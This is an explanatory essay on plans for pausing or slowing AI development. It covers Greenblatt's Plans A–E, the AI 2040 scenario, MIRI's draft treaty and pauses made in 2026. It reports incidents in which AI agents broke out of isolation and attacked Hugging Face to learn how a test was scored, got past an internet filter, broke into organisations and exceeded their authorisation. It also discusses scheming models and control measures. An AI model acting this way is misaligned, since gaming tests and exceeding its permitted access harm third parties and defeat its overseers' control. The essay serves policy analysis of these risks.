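Kokotajlo and colleagues endorse the choice to slow down over the choice to race, but they do not endorse many of the other decisions in the story. They do not offer the slowdown ending as a recommendation. They wrote the race ending first, as it seemed more plausible, and found the slowdown harder to write because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult start. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, has since argued for spreading development over many years, "maybe a decade or so", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

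### Plans A to E

How long a developer can hold capabilities at a plateau depends on who is willing to make the necessary sacrifices. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts strategies by how much political will there is and how much time that would allow for safety work.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
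| B | The US government, which secures a lead | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company, which spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | No slowdown; the team has limited computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

Greenblatt estimates that the risk of AI systems taking over ranges from 7 percent under Plan A to 75 percent under Plan E. After weighing how likely and how dangerous each situation is, he concludes that people working on the problem should concentrate on Plans C and D. That puts much of the responsibility on the staff and leaders of AI companies. Under Plan E, the priority would be to create more political will.

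### Plan C: a company with a few months in hand

Plan C is the plan in which the leading company uses its lead to check alignment work. Greenblatt and Larsen developed it further in a rough draft that accompanies the AI 2040 scenario, and the *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises that draft. They allow for a slightly wider range of leads, from 1 to 12 months, and assume that the company's management would accept a delay of several months to reduce the risk of a takeover but would still lean towards going ahead.

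In the first stage, the company prepares until AI labour speeds up its research about threefold. In the second, AI systems become very useful for safety research, but there is also serious concern that they might be scheming, or secretly working against their developers while appearing to cooperate. The company keeps scaling through this stage and relies on control, meaning monitoring and restrictions designed to prevent serious harm even if a system is scheming.

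The pause begins when AI systems are generally capable enough to take over managing AI development, provided that people can also make them trustworthy. At a minimum, they must be able to automate AI research and the continuing safety work, perhaps after some narrow improvements. The draft calls this level Min-H, for minimum handoff. The definition does not specify how much the systems speed up research. Systems that were good at engineering but poor at conceptual safety work might speed up AI research enormously before reaching Min-H.

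Greenblatt and Larsen would pause this late because a four-month lead yields more safety research when the company has stronger assistants, and because findings about those assistants are more likely to apply to their successors. The argument works only if control can keep the risk fairly low up to that level. If control fails earlier, the company might have to stop earlier, although the draft allows some extra risk at that stage in exchange for more time later.

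During the pause, the company stops raising general capability, and its researchers try to find out whether they can trust the systems they have. They deal with scheming first, because a scheming model could distort any other test. Such a model would also try to avoid being caught, so they test countermeasures mostly on substitutes, such as models trained to behave as a schemer might.

If the developer can rule out scheming, ordinary behavioural tests become much more informative. The developer might test whether a system can do difficult conceptual research by comparing its answers with unpublished work, or by removing an idea from a model and seeing whether the model can rediscover it. The developer trains the system on some kinds of test and holds back others to see whether good behaviour extends beyond the training.

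The roadmap considers scaling further if the main limit on this work is the AI systems' abilities. Greenblatt and Larsen expect the limit to be human understanding instead. Smarter systems would then help the company little, because it would have to hold them back until people had understood and checked their work. This is a practical argument for a plateau, made by people who are planning for only a few months.

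Unlike a plateau, Plan C ends with the company handing off to AI systems, letting them do virtually all the work of developing their successors, managing outside threats and making strategic decisions. The company must still have some of its lead at that point, because the systems will need time to proceed safely. A rival's progress can therefore force the company to decide whether to hand off before it has finished checking. Greenblatt and Larsen accept that the company would sometimes go ahead at substantial risk, and they call a takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely outcome.

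Greenblatt and Larsen also consider ways to get more time. AI systems could develop technology for verifying an international agreement, or produce demonstrations of danger that persuade governments to step in, which would move the world towards Plan B or Plan A. The company could also drop out and give its safety research to whoever takes the lead. They think this may look like the obviously right choice in hindsight, but that chief executives are unlikely to make it. Another option is to copy human minds into computers so that people could keep up with AI systems, but this might take 3 to 5 years even with a massive effort, far longer than Plan C allows.

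### Plan D: no hold at all

Under Plan D, a few people inside the company care about the risk and have limited computing power, while the company scales as fast as it otherwise would. They use AI systems to produce what safety research they can and to prepare for a handoff that is at least plausibly safe. They cannot choose when the scaling stops. They might even do better to leave some of the work for more capable systems, since those are coming anyway.

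Unchecked findings are hardest to avoid in this situation because the team has little capacity for checking and the company does not wait for the results. This may also be the most common situation. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026) reports that AI 2040 rates Plan D as the most likely path, with a probability of 25 to 50 percent. Greenblatt and Larsen expect companies to scale past the important thresholds without measuring them. A handoff could then happen without anyone deciding on it, as people become too slow to follow what the AI systems are doing.

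### How long real leads last

Between February 2024 and June 2026, the top place on Epoch AI's capabilities index changed 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. That is a little shorter than OpenBrain's two-month lead and below the range Greenblatt gave for Plan C.

In the earlier worked example, a developer that held its capabilities constant needed six months to close its safety gap. Even if its checkers had settled every finding immediately, it would have needed two months, which is longer than the median stay at the top. A seven-week hold leaves little time for a check that requires new training runs, and even less for one that depends on results from later use.

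Time at the top of an index is only a rough guide to a lead. The true lead may be shorter, because a company stays at the top until a rival releases a better model, and by then the rival has more than caught up. But a leader has more time than its stay at the top indicates if its unreleased models are further ahead than its public ones. OpenAI, for example, was restricting internal work on Astra by August 7, nearly four weeks before the first customers got access. A leader may not know it has this extra time, because its rivals do not publish their internal progress either. OpenBrain, by contrast, knows how far behind DeepCent is.

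A lead can also run out sooner than expected. Suppose a rival is six months behind at its present pace. If its AI systems then triple the speed of its research, it will catch up in two months. Theft could end the lead at once, since a rival that obtained the leader's parameters would have the same model.

Poor security can also reduce how much a developer loses by holding. If a rival advances mainly by copying leaked models and methods, it slows down when the leader does. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest that American companies in this position might match the pace that China could manage by itself. This would give them more time before a handoff at little loss, though they might never fully stop.

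### What developers paused in 2026

OpenAI's pauses followed a break-in by its own agents. In mid-July, agents taking a test of hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

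On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning intended for deployment of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). These steps added to the August 7 restrictions on Astra. OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on September 3.

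The next pause was broader. On September 20 an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would also pause all other training, testing and running of its most capable models that involved tool use, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI gave no date for resuming but said it would first have to be confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

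OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. One of the models had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic said in an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks.

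Under the terms made public, none of these pauses depended on people checking a body of alignment findings. The companies were mainly waiting for better containment, which is much easier to check. An engineer can test within hours whether a new filter blocks the request that got through the old one. But a better filter doesn't settle the alignment question of whether the model would look for another way out.

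The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to a hold based on alignment evidence, because the reported reason was the model's behaviour. But it delayed a public release, which is a much weaker step than limiting the capabilities of systems inside the company. Anthropic's later delay to pretraining directly affects capability. At six weeks or more, it is nearly as long as the median stay at the top of Epoch's index, so by that measure it could use up a typical lead.

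### Anthropic's changed pledge and Amodei's "extra year or two"

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, previously committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

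In Carlsmith's terms, Anthropic left open the possibility of burning a lead and withdrew its promise to drop out. The change may be justified if a less careful company would take Anthropic's place. But when the leader changes every few weeks, a company can nearly always say that its lead is not significant. The new policy still allows a pause, and Anthropic did pause some of its training that summer. It made those decisions case by case, though, so rivals and governments cannot count on it to pause again.

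Anthropic's chief executive has since asked for far more time than a lead could provide. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei called for "an extra year or two". Even one year is more than seven times the median stay at the top of the index. He proposed three steps to slow the pace: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. The other two depend on competitors and governments also agreeing to slow down.

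## Governments agree on a ceiling at top-expert level

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 9, 2026) starts from cooperation between countries, the last of Amodei's three steps. Thomas Larsen led the work, and his five co-authors include Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt. They describe year by year how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They call this course Plan A, the name Greenblatt had used for a similar strategy in 2025. They recommend Plan A rather than predict it, and they assume that the US government chooses well while other governments pursue their own interests as usual.

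### From the deal to the handover

In the scenario, the US President proposes to China in 2029 that the two countries stop racing to superintelligence, and China accepts. They first have to find the world's AI chips. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), owners of large data centres and their suppliers publish what they have bought and sold. The rule first applies to companies that bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips), worth about $100 million. Within a year it applies to every company with more than 0.001 percent of the world's AI computing power, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents.

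Inspectors from each country visit the other's sites. They fail to trace about 1 percent of the chips sold, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or owners had retired the chips. Satellite images later reveal half of these chips, and both governments offer money and amnesty to anyone who declares the rest. By the end of 2029, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of AI computing power.

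Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, gives a slightly different figure in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He says the team estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, which leaves 1.5 percent for a secret project. With either figure, the plan has to tolerate some hidden chips. The team calculates that a project using them would need more than a decade to become dangerous, but says in *Additional research for Plan A* that its members are quite uncertain about this and had different intuitions.

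The two countries also jointly control the supply of new chips. Few companies design AI chips and few factories make them, so auditors at the factories can check that every chip goes to a licensed customer. All chips, old and new, end up in licensed data centres that both sides inspect. Monitoring devices there show whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one. During the first year, developers may run models but not train them.

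The first monitoring hardware would cost a few billion dollars and later add 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. Alexander thinks the technology would take one to two years to develop. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, concludes from deliberately pessimistic assumptions that governments could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The scenario has the devices installed in the first year of the deal, so engineers would have to start work on them before the deal is made.

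Training resumes in 2030 under a body called the Consortium, which most countries have joined. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba still build and sell models, but they have to publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to the models. They keep the parameters secret. A capability ceiling applies everywhere, and the United States and China raise it at the same time and rate. The Consortium lets capabilities grow mainly through more computing power and tries to hold back new algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but nobody can recall an algorithm once it has spread.

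The ceiling stops rising in 2035 at "top-expert-dominating AI", which at least matches top human experts in every field and is cheaper and faster than they are. The number of such systems doubles once or twice a year. The level is therefore well above the single skilled researcher that OpenAI had in mind in 2023.

At first, nobody knows whether these systems can be trusted. People use them to develop successors that will do alignment research honestly, and then put tens of billions of researcher-years into the problem, by Alexander's estimate. In the best case, they replace today's neural networks with a more mathematical kind of AI that they can prove is aligned. Meanwhile, governments and the public debate which values the final systems should have and how far those systems should obey governments.

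In 2040 regulators gradually loosen the requirements. People hand over institutions and equipment to AI systems until they can no longer shut down all the systems. Alexander explains that human leaders would keep control of everyday policy, while an aligned AI would control the nuclear missiles and could refuse to launch them unless there was good reason. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards in the scenario, but Alexander says this is for the sake of the story. Superintelligence requires stronger proof of alignment than the handover does, and he would wait until 2100 if the trusted systems said they needed that long.

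Alexander says the pause lasts about ten years, but in the scenario it runs from 2035 to 2040, which is about five. Ten years is the time from the start of the Consortium's rules in 2030 to superintelligence.

### Why the authors stop there

The plan keeps capabilities at this level until alignment is solved, because it relies on control to keep the systems safe in the meantime. The data centres' outside connections are so slow that copying a model's parameters out would take decades, and guards search people for storage devices. AI systems from other companies and countries watch every action and report anything suspicious to human monitors. Developers also build misaligned models on purpose to test whether they could break out. Alexander believes that these measures can contain systems at the level of the best humans, if people take enough care, but not a superintelligence. He also hopes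 that these systems will resemble current ones closely enough for existing alignment methods to mostly work.

There is little room for error in deciding where to set the ceiling. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes an estimate that, if development continued at full speed, only two months would separate top-expert-dominating AI from superintelligence. Testers who underestimated a model by two months of progress could approve a system that control was never meant to contain. Even without such a mistake, Hamamoto notes, the case for relying on control starts to weaken during the pause.

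The authors do not want to stop earlier, because weaker systems would contribute less to alignment research and the deal may not last. Alexander points out that the START treaties on nuclear arms lasted a few decades and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely two years. A long delay would also give a hidden project time to catch up. Eventually chips and algorithms might improve so much that someone could train a dangerous system on a university's hardware, and inspectors could not find every machine of that size. In the meantime, nuclear war and engineered pandemics would remain possible, and aligned AI might help prevent them.

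These are reasons to use the time well, but they do not show that expert level is the right place to stop. Plan A needs its deal to hold from 2029 to 2040, yet the authors think that even a well-run halt at present capabilities, which they call Plan S, could plausibly collapse within a decade or so. Plan A's advantage would be that the world had done more alignment research by the time a deal collapsed. The authors accept that people should prefer Plan S if they expect the deal to be stable and think that more capable systems would add little to safety or would be too dangerous.

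### Destroying computing power if the deal fails

If the deal collapsed during the pause, many countries would have expert-level AI and far more chips than they had in 2029. The proposed remedy is Mutually Assured Compute Destruction, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where the rival's forces could reach them most easily. If the deal breaks down, American and Canadian forces move in on the Chinese data centres, and China destroys its chips before they can be captured. The United States likewise destroys its chips in Mongolia. Algorithms and copies of models may survive, but little hardware is left to run them.

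To return to the amount of AI computing power the world had early in the deal, the two countries would have to destroy over 99.5 percent of what exists by 2034. If 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001 percent of the early total, that total is about 280 million H100-equivalents. By 2034 it has reached 60 billion, more than 200 times as much. If 5 percent escaped destruction, the world would still have more than ten times the early total.

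Tom Davidson compares this build-up to dry tinder in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Plan A holds back the software progress that could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, while letting people accumulate the computing power that would make such an explosion much faster, perhaps ten times as fast. The overhang also includes software, because companies publish new algorithms and the Consortium forbids the dangerous ones. A country that left the deal could start using all the forbidden methods almost at once. Davidson adds that the number of companies and countries able to do this would grow throughout the 2030s.

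The plan relies mainly on mutual destruction to deal with this problem, which its authors knew about. Larsen thinks the build-up is worth its risks only if fast scaling brings large benefits, verification works, and the threat to destroy the chips is reliable. The last condition looks the hardest to meet. By 2035, AI systems and robots do about 85 percent of all work by value, so a government that destroyed its chips would also wreck its own economy. That is a strong reason to keep the deal, but a government might well tolerate a little cheating by its rival for the same reason. A government that planned to leave the deal would first look for ways to protect its chips.

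### The authors' odds

According to the summary of Kokotajlo's interview, the authors see a 5 to 20 percent chance that Plan A or something like it will happen. In a supplement to the scenario, five of the authors give estimates ranging from 3 to 15 percent. Lifland also estimates there how each plan would turn out if someone attempted it starting in early 2029.

| Plan | Authors' odds that it happens | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future |
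|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
| B: sabotage China to gain time (physical attacks) | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 8–25% | 45% | 25% |
| C: the leading company spends its lead | 10–20% | 40% | 20% |
| D: race | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |

Lifland's figure implies a 28 percent chance of a takeover under Plan A. He says he has very little confidence in the exact numbers, but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even under Plan A, and compares it to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Greenblatt's 2025 estimate for his own version of Plan A was 7 percent. These estimates, from people who helped write the same proposal, differ by a factor of four, though they don't measure exactly the same thing, since Lifland took the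 middle of a range of better and worse ways to carry out the plan.

### Whether rivals would agree

Whether two rivals would accept a ceiling depends on what each would gain by breaking it. Carlsmith thinks the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people see it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone. Each does best to hunt the stag if the other does too, and a hare if not.

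In Carlsmith's two-country example, the extinction risk was 50 percent if your country won the race, 60 percent if the rival did, and 10 percent if neither rushed. To see what each country would do, one also has to say how much it values the outcomes in which people survive. Suppose that a world led by your own country is worth 1, a shared world 0.7, a world led by the rival 0.4, and extinction 0. Suppose also that if both countries rush, each is equally likely to win. Multiplying the value of each outcome by the chance of survival gives your country's expected results:

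| | Rival holds | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
| You rush | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | half of 0.50 + half of 0.16 = 0.33 |

If the rival holds, you do better to hold too, because winning the race is not worth the extra 40 percentage points of extinction risk. If the rival rushes, you do better to rush. When both countries see it this way, both holding and both rushing are stable, and each country's choice depends on what it expects of the other. With these values, you do better to hold if you think the rival is at least 57 percent likely to hold. Inspections can raise that confidence. Carlsmith warns that pessimism can lower it, because a country that assumes its rival will rush gives the rival a reason to rush.

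The result depends heavily on how much a country wants to win. If a country valued a shared world at 0.6, it would need to be 81 percent sure that its rival would hold before holding itself. If the value were below about 0.56, the country would do better to rush even if it were certain that the rival would hold, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

The agreement also fails if a government thinks the danger is small. Suppose a country puts the risk of extinction from superintelligence at only 5 percent, no matter who builds it, and its own chance of winning the race at 80 percent. Racing is then worth about 0.84 to it, while a shared world is worth at most 0.7. Carlsmith notes that such a country would not want a deal even if everyone kept to it. A country with the same estimate of the risk but a 50 percent chance of winning would get about 0.67 from racing, so it would want the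 deal but also be tempted to cheat.

This may make China easier to persuade than the United States. In the scenario, China is behind in 2029, has fewer chips and expects to fall further behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The United States would give up a lead. The authors expect the leading American AI companies to oppose the plan strongly and to find patriotic reasons to do so. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that politicians will link AI to China at all, and thinks the US government might take over the companies, which are unpopular and hold technology of military value.

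Real governments can also exceed a ceiling slightly. A commenter in another discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan argues that each country can always gain an advantage from AI slightly more powerful than the ceiling allows, and that countries that fear AI would set a lower ceiling and then exceed that. In the commenter's example, a small breach raises the extinction risk from 10% to 11% but raises the value of the future to the cheating country from 0.7 to 0.8. The expected value of cheating is then 0.89 × 0.8 = 0.71, compared with 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 for keeping the deal. Fear of extinction can deter an all-out race without deterring small breaches, so inspectors would have to catch those too. Someone replied that countries sometimes keep their word even when it is against their interests. That is true, but neither side can use it to judge how far to trust the other.

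### Approving the next step means sharing secrets

Carlsmith thinks a system of restraint needs a way to approve further progress as well as forbid it. He imagines safety standards that apply again at every new level of capability, and he counts the approval process among the hardest parts to design. When rivals agree to a halt, an inspector only has to confirm that nobody is training a new model. Approving a new model is harder because the inspector has to judge whether it is safe, which may require knowing how the developer trained it. A rival could use that knowledge to build the same model.

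Plan A avoids this by making the methods public. Other companies and outside auditors can then look for dangers, and a developer would find it very hard to give a model hidden loyalties. But publication also lets dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leader. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's post about *AI 2040* objects that publication is irreversible and works against efforts to protect AI research from theft. The commenter adds that when people are this uncertain, they should prefer policies they can change later. Plan A does keep the parameters of the best models secret. Otherwise a hidden project could use the models to start an intelligence explosion, and terrorists could remove the models' safeguards and use them to design biological weapons.

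Another critic would rather forbid researchers to share their discoveries, because most progress in AI has come from researchers building on each other's published ideas. One author replied that such a ban would make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety cases, but was open to it if the political will existed and the drawbacks could be reduced. A further difficulty discussed in the same exchange is that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could secretly run a superintelligence on a few hidden chips.

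Sharing the research still leaves governments to decide what to forbid. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the scenario describes in detail how national regulators would bind companies, but gives no procedure for governments to agree on what the regulators should prohibit. In the scenario, a country that dislikes some research will raise it with the others, and they will perhaps agree to ban it. Two governments able to cripple each other's economies would probably want to know beforehand how they would settle a dispute.

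One reader imagines how such a dispute might go. An Indian company publishes too little about a new training dataset, and academics suspect that it has made the company's model smarter. The small American agency responsible is busy with complaints about bias and about a data centre that harms fish. By the time it raises the matter with India, European and American companies have copied the method. When signs of scheming appear months later, the President has to persuade other leaders to roll back a method everyone is already using. The reader doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress to less than half its normal speed in this way. Romeo Dean, another co-author, has conceded on a podcast that publication alone would not discourage companies from seeking new algorithms, and that discouraging them would depend mostly on regulation.

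The same reader would instead have governments dismantle the chip industry by destroying many existing chips, the factories and the machines that equip them, all of which are easier to control than ideas. If the deal then failed, the world would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild. One author thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but was unsure. A secret project with 100,000 chips would have a much greater advantage than under Plan A, because so few chips would be left in the world.

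### What the US and China have agreed so far

Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that he regretted having almost nothing important happen in the scenario before the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic regulation would be easier to achieve and would make the deal more likely. He was also encouraged by a petition in which a thousand employees of AI companies said the government should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate this with other governments. By his account, OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed the petition.

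After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on September 25, 2026 that the two governments would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The United States said both sides had agreed to the term, but China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

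A channel for incidents lets one government warn the other when something has gone wrong, but it does not locate chips or limit what anyone trains. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the United States to go further and use its dialogue with China to draw up joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. This preparation would be useful even if neither government wanted a ceiling yet, because the monitoring devices would take years to build and install.

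## The case for stopping sooner

Some people think that AI development should stop as soon as governments can arrange it, and that a plan to stop at human level will probably fail. In their view, stopping gets harder as AI gets better.

### Why human level may be a bad place to stop

In July 2026 Michael Dickens gave four reasons to expect this. The first is that a human-level AI, which he defines as one that can do most jobs at least as well as skilled humans, would make a lot of money. Developers would be tempted to build the next one, and industry lobbyists would fight a pause. A plateau would ease this pressure a little, since companies could keep selling the systems they had, but they would still give up the profits from better ones.

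The second reason to stop sooner is that an AI able to speed up safety research could also speed up capability research, probably by more because capability gains are easier to measure. Secret projects would then be harder to catch, because one person with the latest model might be able to do AI research that once took a team of PhDs.

Dickens's third reason concerns a company that races ahead and plans to use up its lead by pausing at the last minute. Continuing at that point might kill everyone, but pausing would certainly lose the company profits, and a rival might kill everyone anyway. Dickens expects this pressure to distort the company's beliefs in favour of continuing. Events in 2026 support him only in part, since OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some training, though only for weeks.

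Lastly, nobody knows what society would look like once AI could replace human labour, work faster and more cheaply, and be copied at will. Dickens thinks it is risky to let that happen before stopping and to assume that a plan made earlier will still work.

Dickens concedes that the public already dislikes AI and will dislike it much more if it takes people's jobs, which might create enough political will to outweigh the commercial pressure. He hopes it does, but he would not wait for it. Job losses and profits would grow together, so it is hard to predict which would influence governments more.

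### Grace's case for pausing as soon as possible

Dickens was adding to a post by Katja Grace (2026), *AI pause the case for ASAP*, which answers the usual reasons for waiting. One is that pausing at the last possible moment would give safety researchers the best AI to work with. Grace replies that nobody can stop AI development at a precise moment, and that development would keep getting more dangerous while governments tried to stop it. If superintelligence could follow top-expert-dominating AI within two months, as in the estimate for AI 2040, a government that took three months to stop its companies would be too late. Plan A mostly avoids this problem because it slows development years before the ceiling stops rising. Grace's objection applies more to governments that let companies race until the danger is obvious.

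Grace expects a first pause to make a second more likely, though some people think the world can pause only once. Grace argues that many people don't support a pause because they think it impossible, and that a first pause would prove them wrong and leave behind the means to carry out a second. But one commenter on Grace's post pointed out that measures against COVID-19 had produced organised opposition as well as experience. Another thought an early pause was about equally likely to help or hurt the chances of a later one, because pausing when the risk was low might let China catch up. For a company acting alone, a pause is more limited, since the company can use up its lead only once.

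Grace also doubts that a pause would cause a public backlash if no disaster followed. She thinks people dislike AI but feel powerless, and would become more active if they saw institutions change its course. She rejects the objection that the models aren't dangerous yet, because some already seem somewhat dangerous and nobody can tell how dangerous the newest are. She thinks people who wait until they are confident of the danger will start acting far too late. She wrote this shortly before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

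Commenters disagreed about how long it would take to bring about a stop. One thought the US government could largely achieve it by ordering the big companies to stop and settling the details later, and cited the government's recent controls on Anthropic's model Fable. Another replied that pausing public releases doesn't help if development continues. A third expected years of lobbying and negotiation, followed by an agreement that would take effect two years later.

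*Stop AI Now* argues that waiting for better AI research assistants works only if people know where the danger begins, stop before they reach it, and make sure that nobody disables the means of stopping in the meantime. If each of these conditions were 70 percent likely and independent of the others, the plan would work about a third of the time.

### The agreement proposed by MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, has drafted a treaty for stopping early. Four members of its Technical Governance Team wrote the draft, which appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress before anyone builds an AI able to automate AI research, an ability that a plateau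 near human level would depend on.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it. Their treaty therefore limits the number of operations used in training.

| Training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed | Up to about a week |
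| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Inspectors must approve it | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | More than two years |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned | More than ten weeks |

A model with 100 billion parameters reaches the upper limit after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens, by the rule C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The limit is deliberately low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took three times as much compute as the limit allows, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by the middle of that year. People could keep using these models but could not retrain them heavily.

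Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, countries would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared sites. Inspectors would watch the chips with tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the owners had described it truthfully. U.S. and Chinese inspectors would each have to give written approval at the site before a medium-sized training run.

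A country that suspected a hidden project could request an inspection, and the host would have 24 hours to grant access. But the treaty's executive council has to approve each inspection by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services and whistleblowers, whom the treaty protects and offers asylum.

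The 16-chip limit works better against training new models than against retraining existing ones. An undeclared cluster just within that limit would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but only about ten weeks to reach the computation limit for retraining an existing model.

Because better algorithms could make small training runs dangerous, the treaty also restricts research. The restrictions cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training over many unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. A technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under supervision. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked in these fields, track where they were employed, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this may be feasible because the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical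 staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. It would be much less feasible if one person with a capable model could do the work of a team, as Dickens fears.

Researchers could still run existing models, do any training below 10²² operations, and develop AI for particular uses such as medicine, materials science and robotics. The technical body could also exempt activities such as safety evaluations and self-driving cars, even above the upper limit. But medium-sized training runs could use only methods on an approved list, so researchers could try a new alignment method freely only in small experiments. The half-hour training runs by Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents would probably be small enough, but replications on large models would need permission.

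Scher and colleagues want to stop before AI can do AI research, partly because this would make the treaty easier to enforce. Inspectors could then concentrate on what people train. Once a model can substantially automate AI research, inspectors also have to control what people use it for, which requires far more intrusive monitoring. In August 2025, it was not obvious that running existing models could bring superintelligence much closer. That doubt is harder to maintain now that METR tentatively attributes most of the speed-up at Anthropic to AI. A treaty signed today would probably need some of the controls on use that Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid.

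### Enhancing human researchers

Scher and colleagues would prepare for a halt of several decades because they expect alignment to be difficult and think five years might not be enough. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. They would rather use a halt to make human researchers more intelligent, for example through biotechnology, than trust AI systems with alignment.

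Enhanced researchers would still be human, so nobody would first have to work out how to make an artificial researcher honest. They could also help check AI-generated alignment work, which Greenblatt and Larsen expect to be limited mainly by human understanding.

Enhancing human researchers would take a long time. If scientists selected or edited embryos, the first researchers would need about 20 years to grow up. Copying human minds into computers might be faster, but Greenblatt and Larsen estimate that it would still take years. Carlsmith adds that enhanced researchers might eventually have to study real AI systems. People would then have to decide which experiments were safe and when to allow stronger models, as they would under any other plan.

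### Who would do the research, and for how long

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks governments should be able to restrain AI when safety requires it. But he considers human alignment researchers "too scarce and slow", and sees automated alignment research as a main purpose of any slowdown. Current systems may be too weak to automate this research, since people still have to set the priorities and judge the results. If AI stopped at its present level, alignment would depend mostly on the people who work on it today, with AI speeding up their coding and experiments. They would need less alignment knowledge to make the existing systems safe, but just as much to prepare for superintelligence.

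Scher and colleagues doubt that waiting for stronger assistants would solve this. The first human-level systems may be unable to align a superintelligence quickly, while more capable ones would be better at the research but also more dangerous if misaligned. The systems would also need to be aligned, or controllable enough for people to get useful work from them, and Scher and colleagues think neither is likely. They accept that automating alignment research might work if companies had a detailed plan and acted much more cautiously, but call it an irresponsible gamble. AI 2040 is more optimistic about control.

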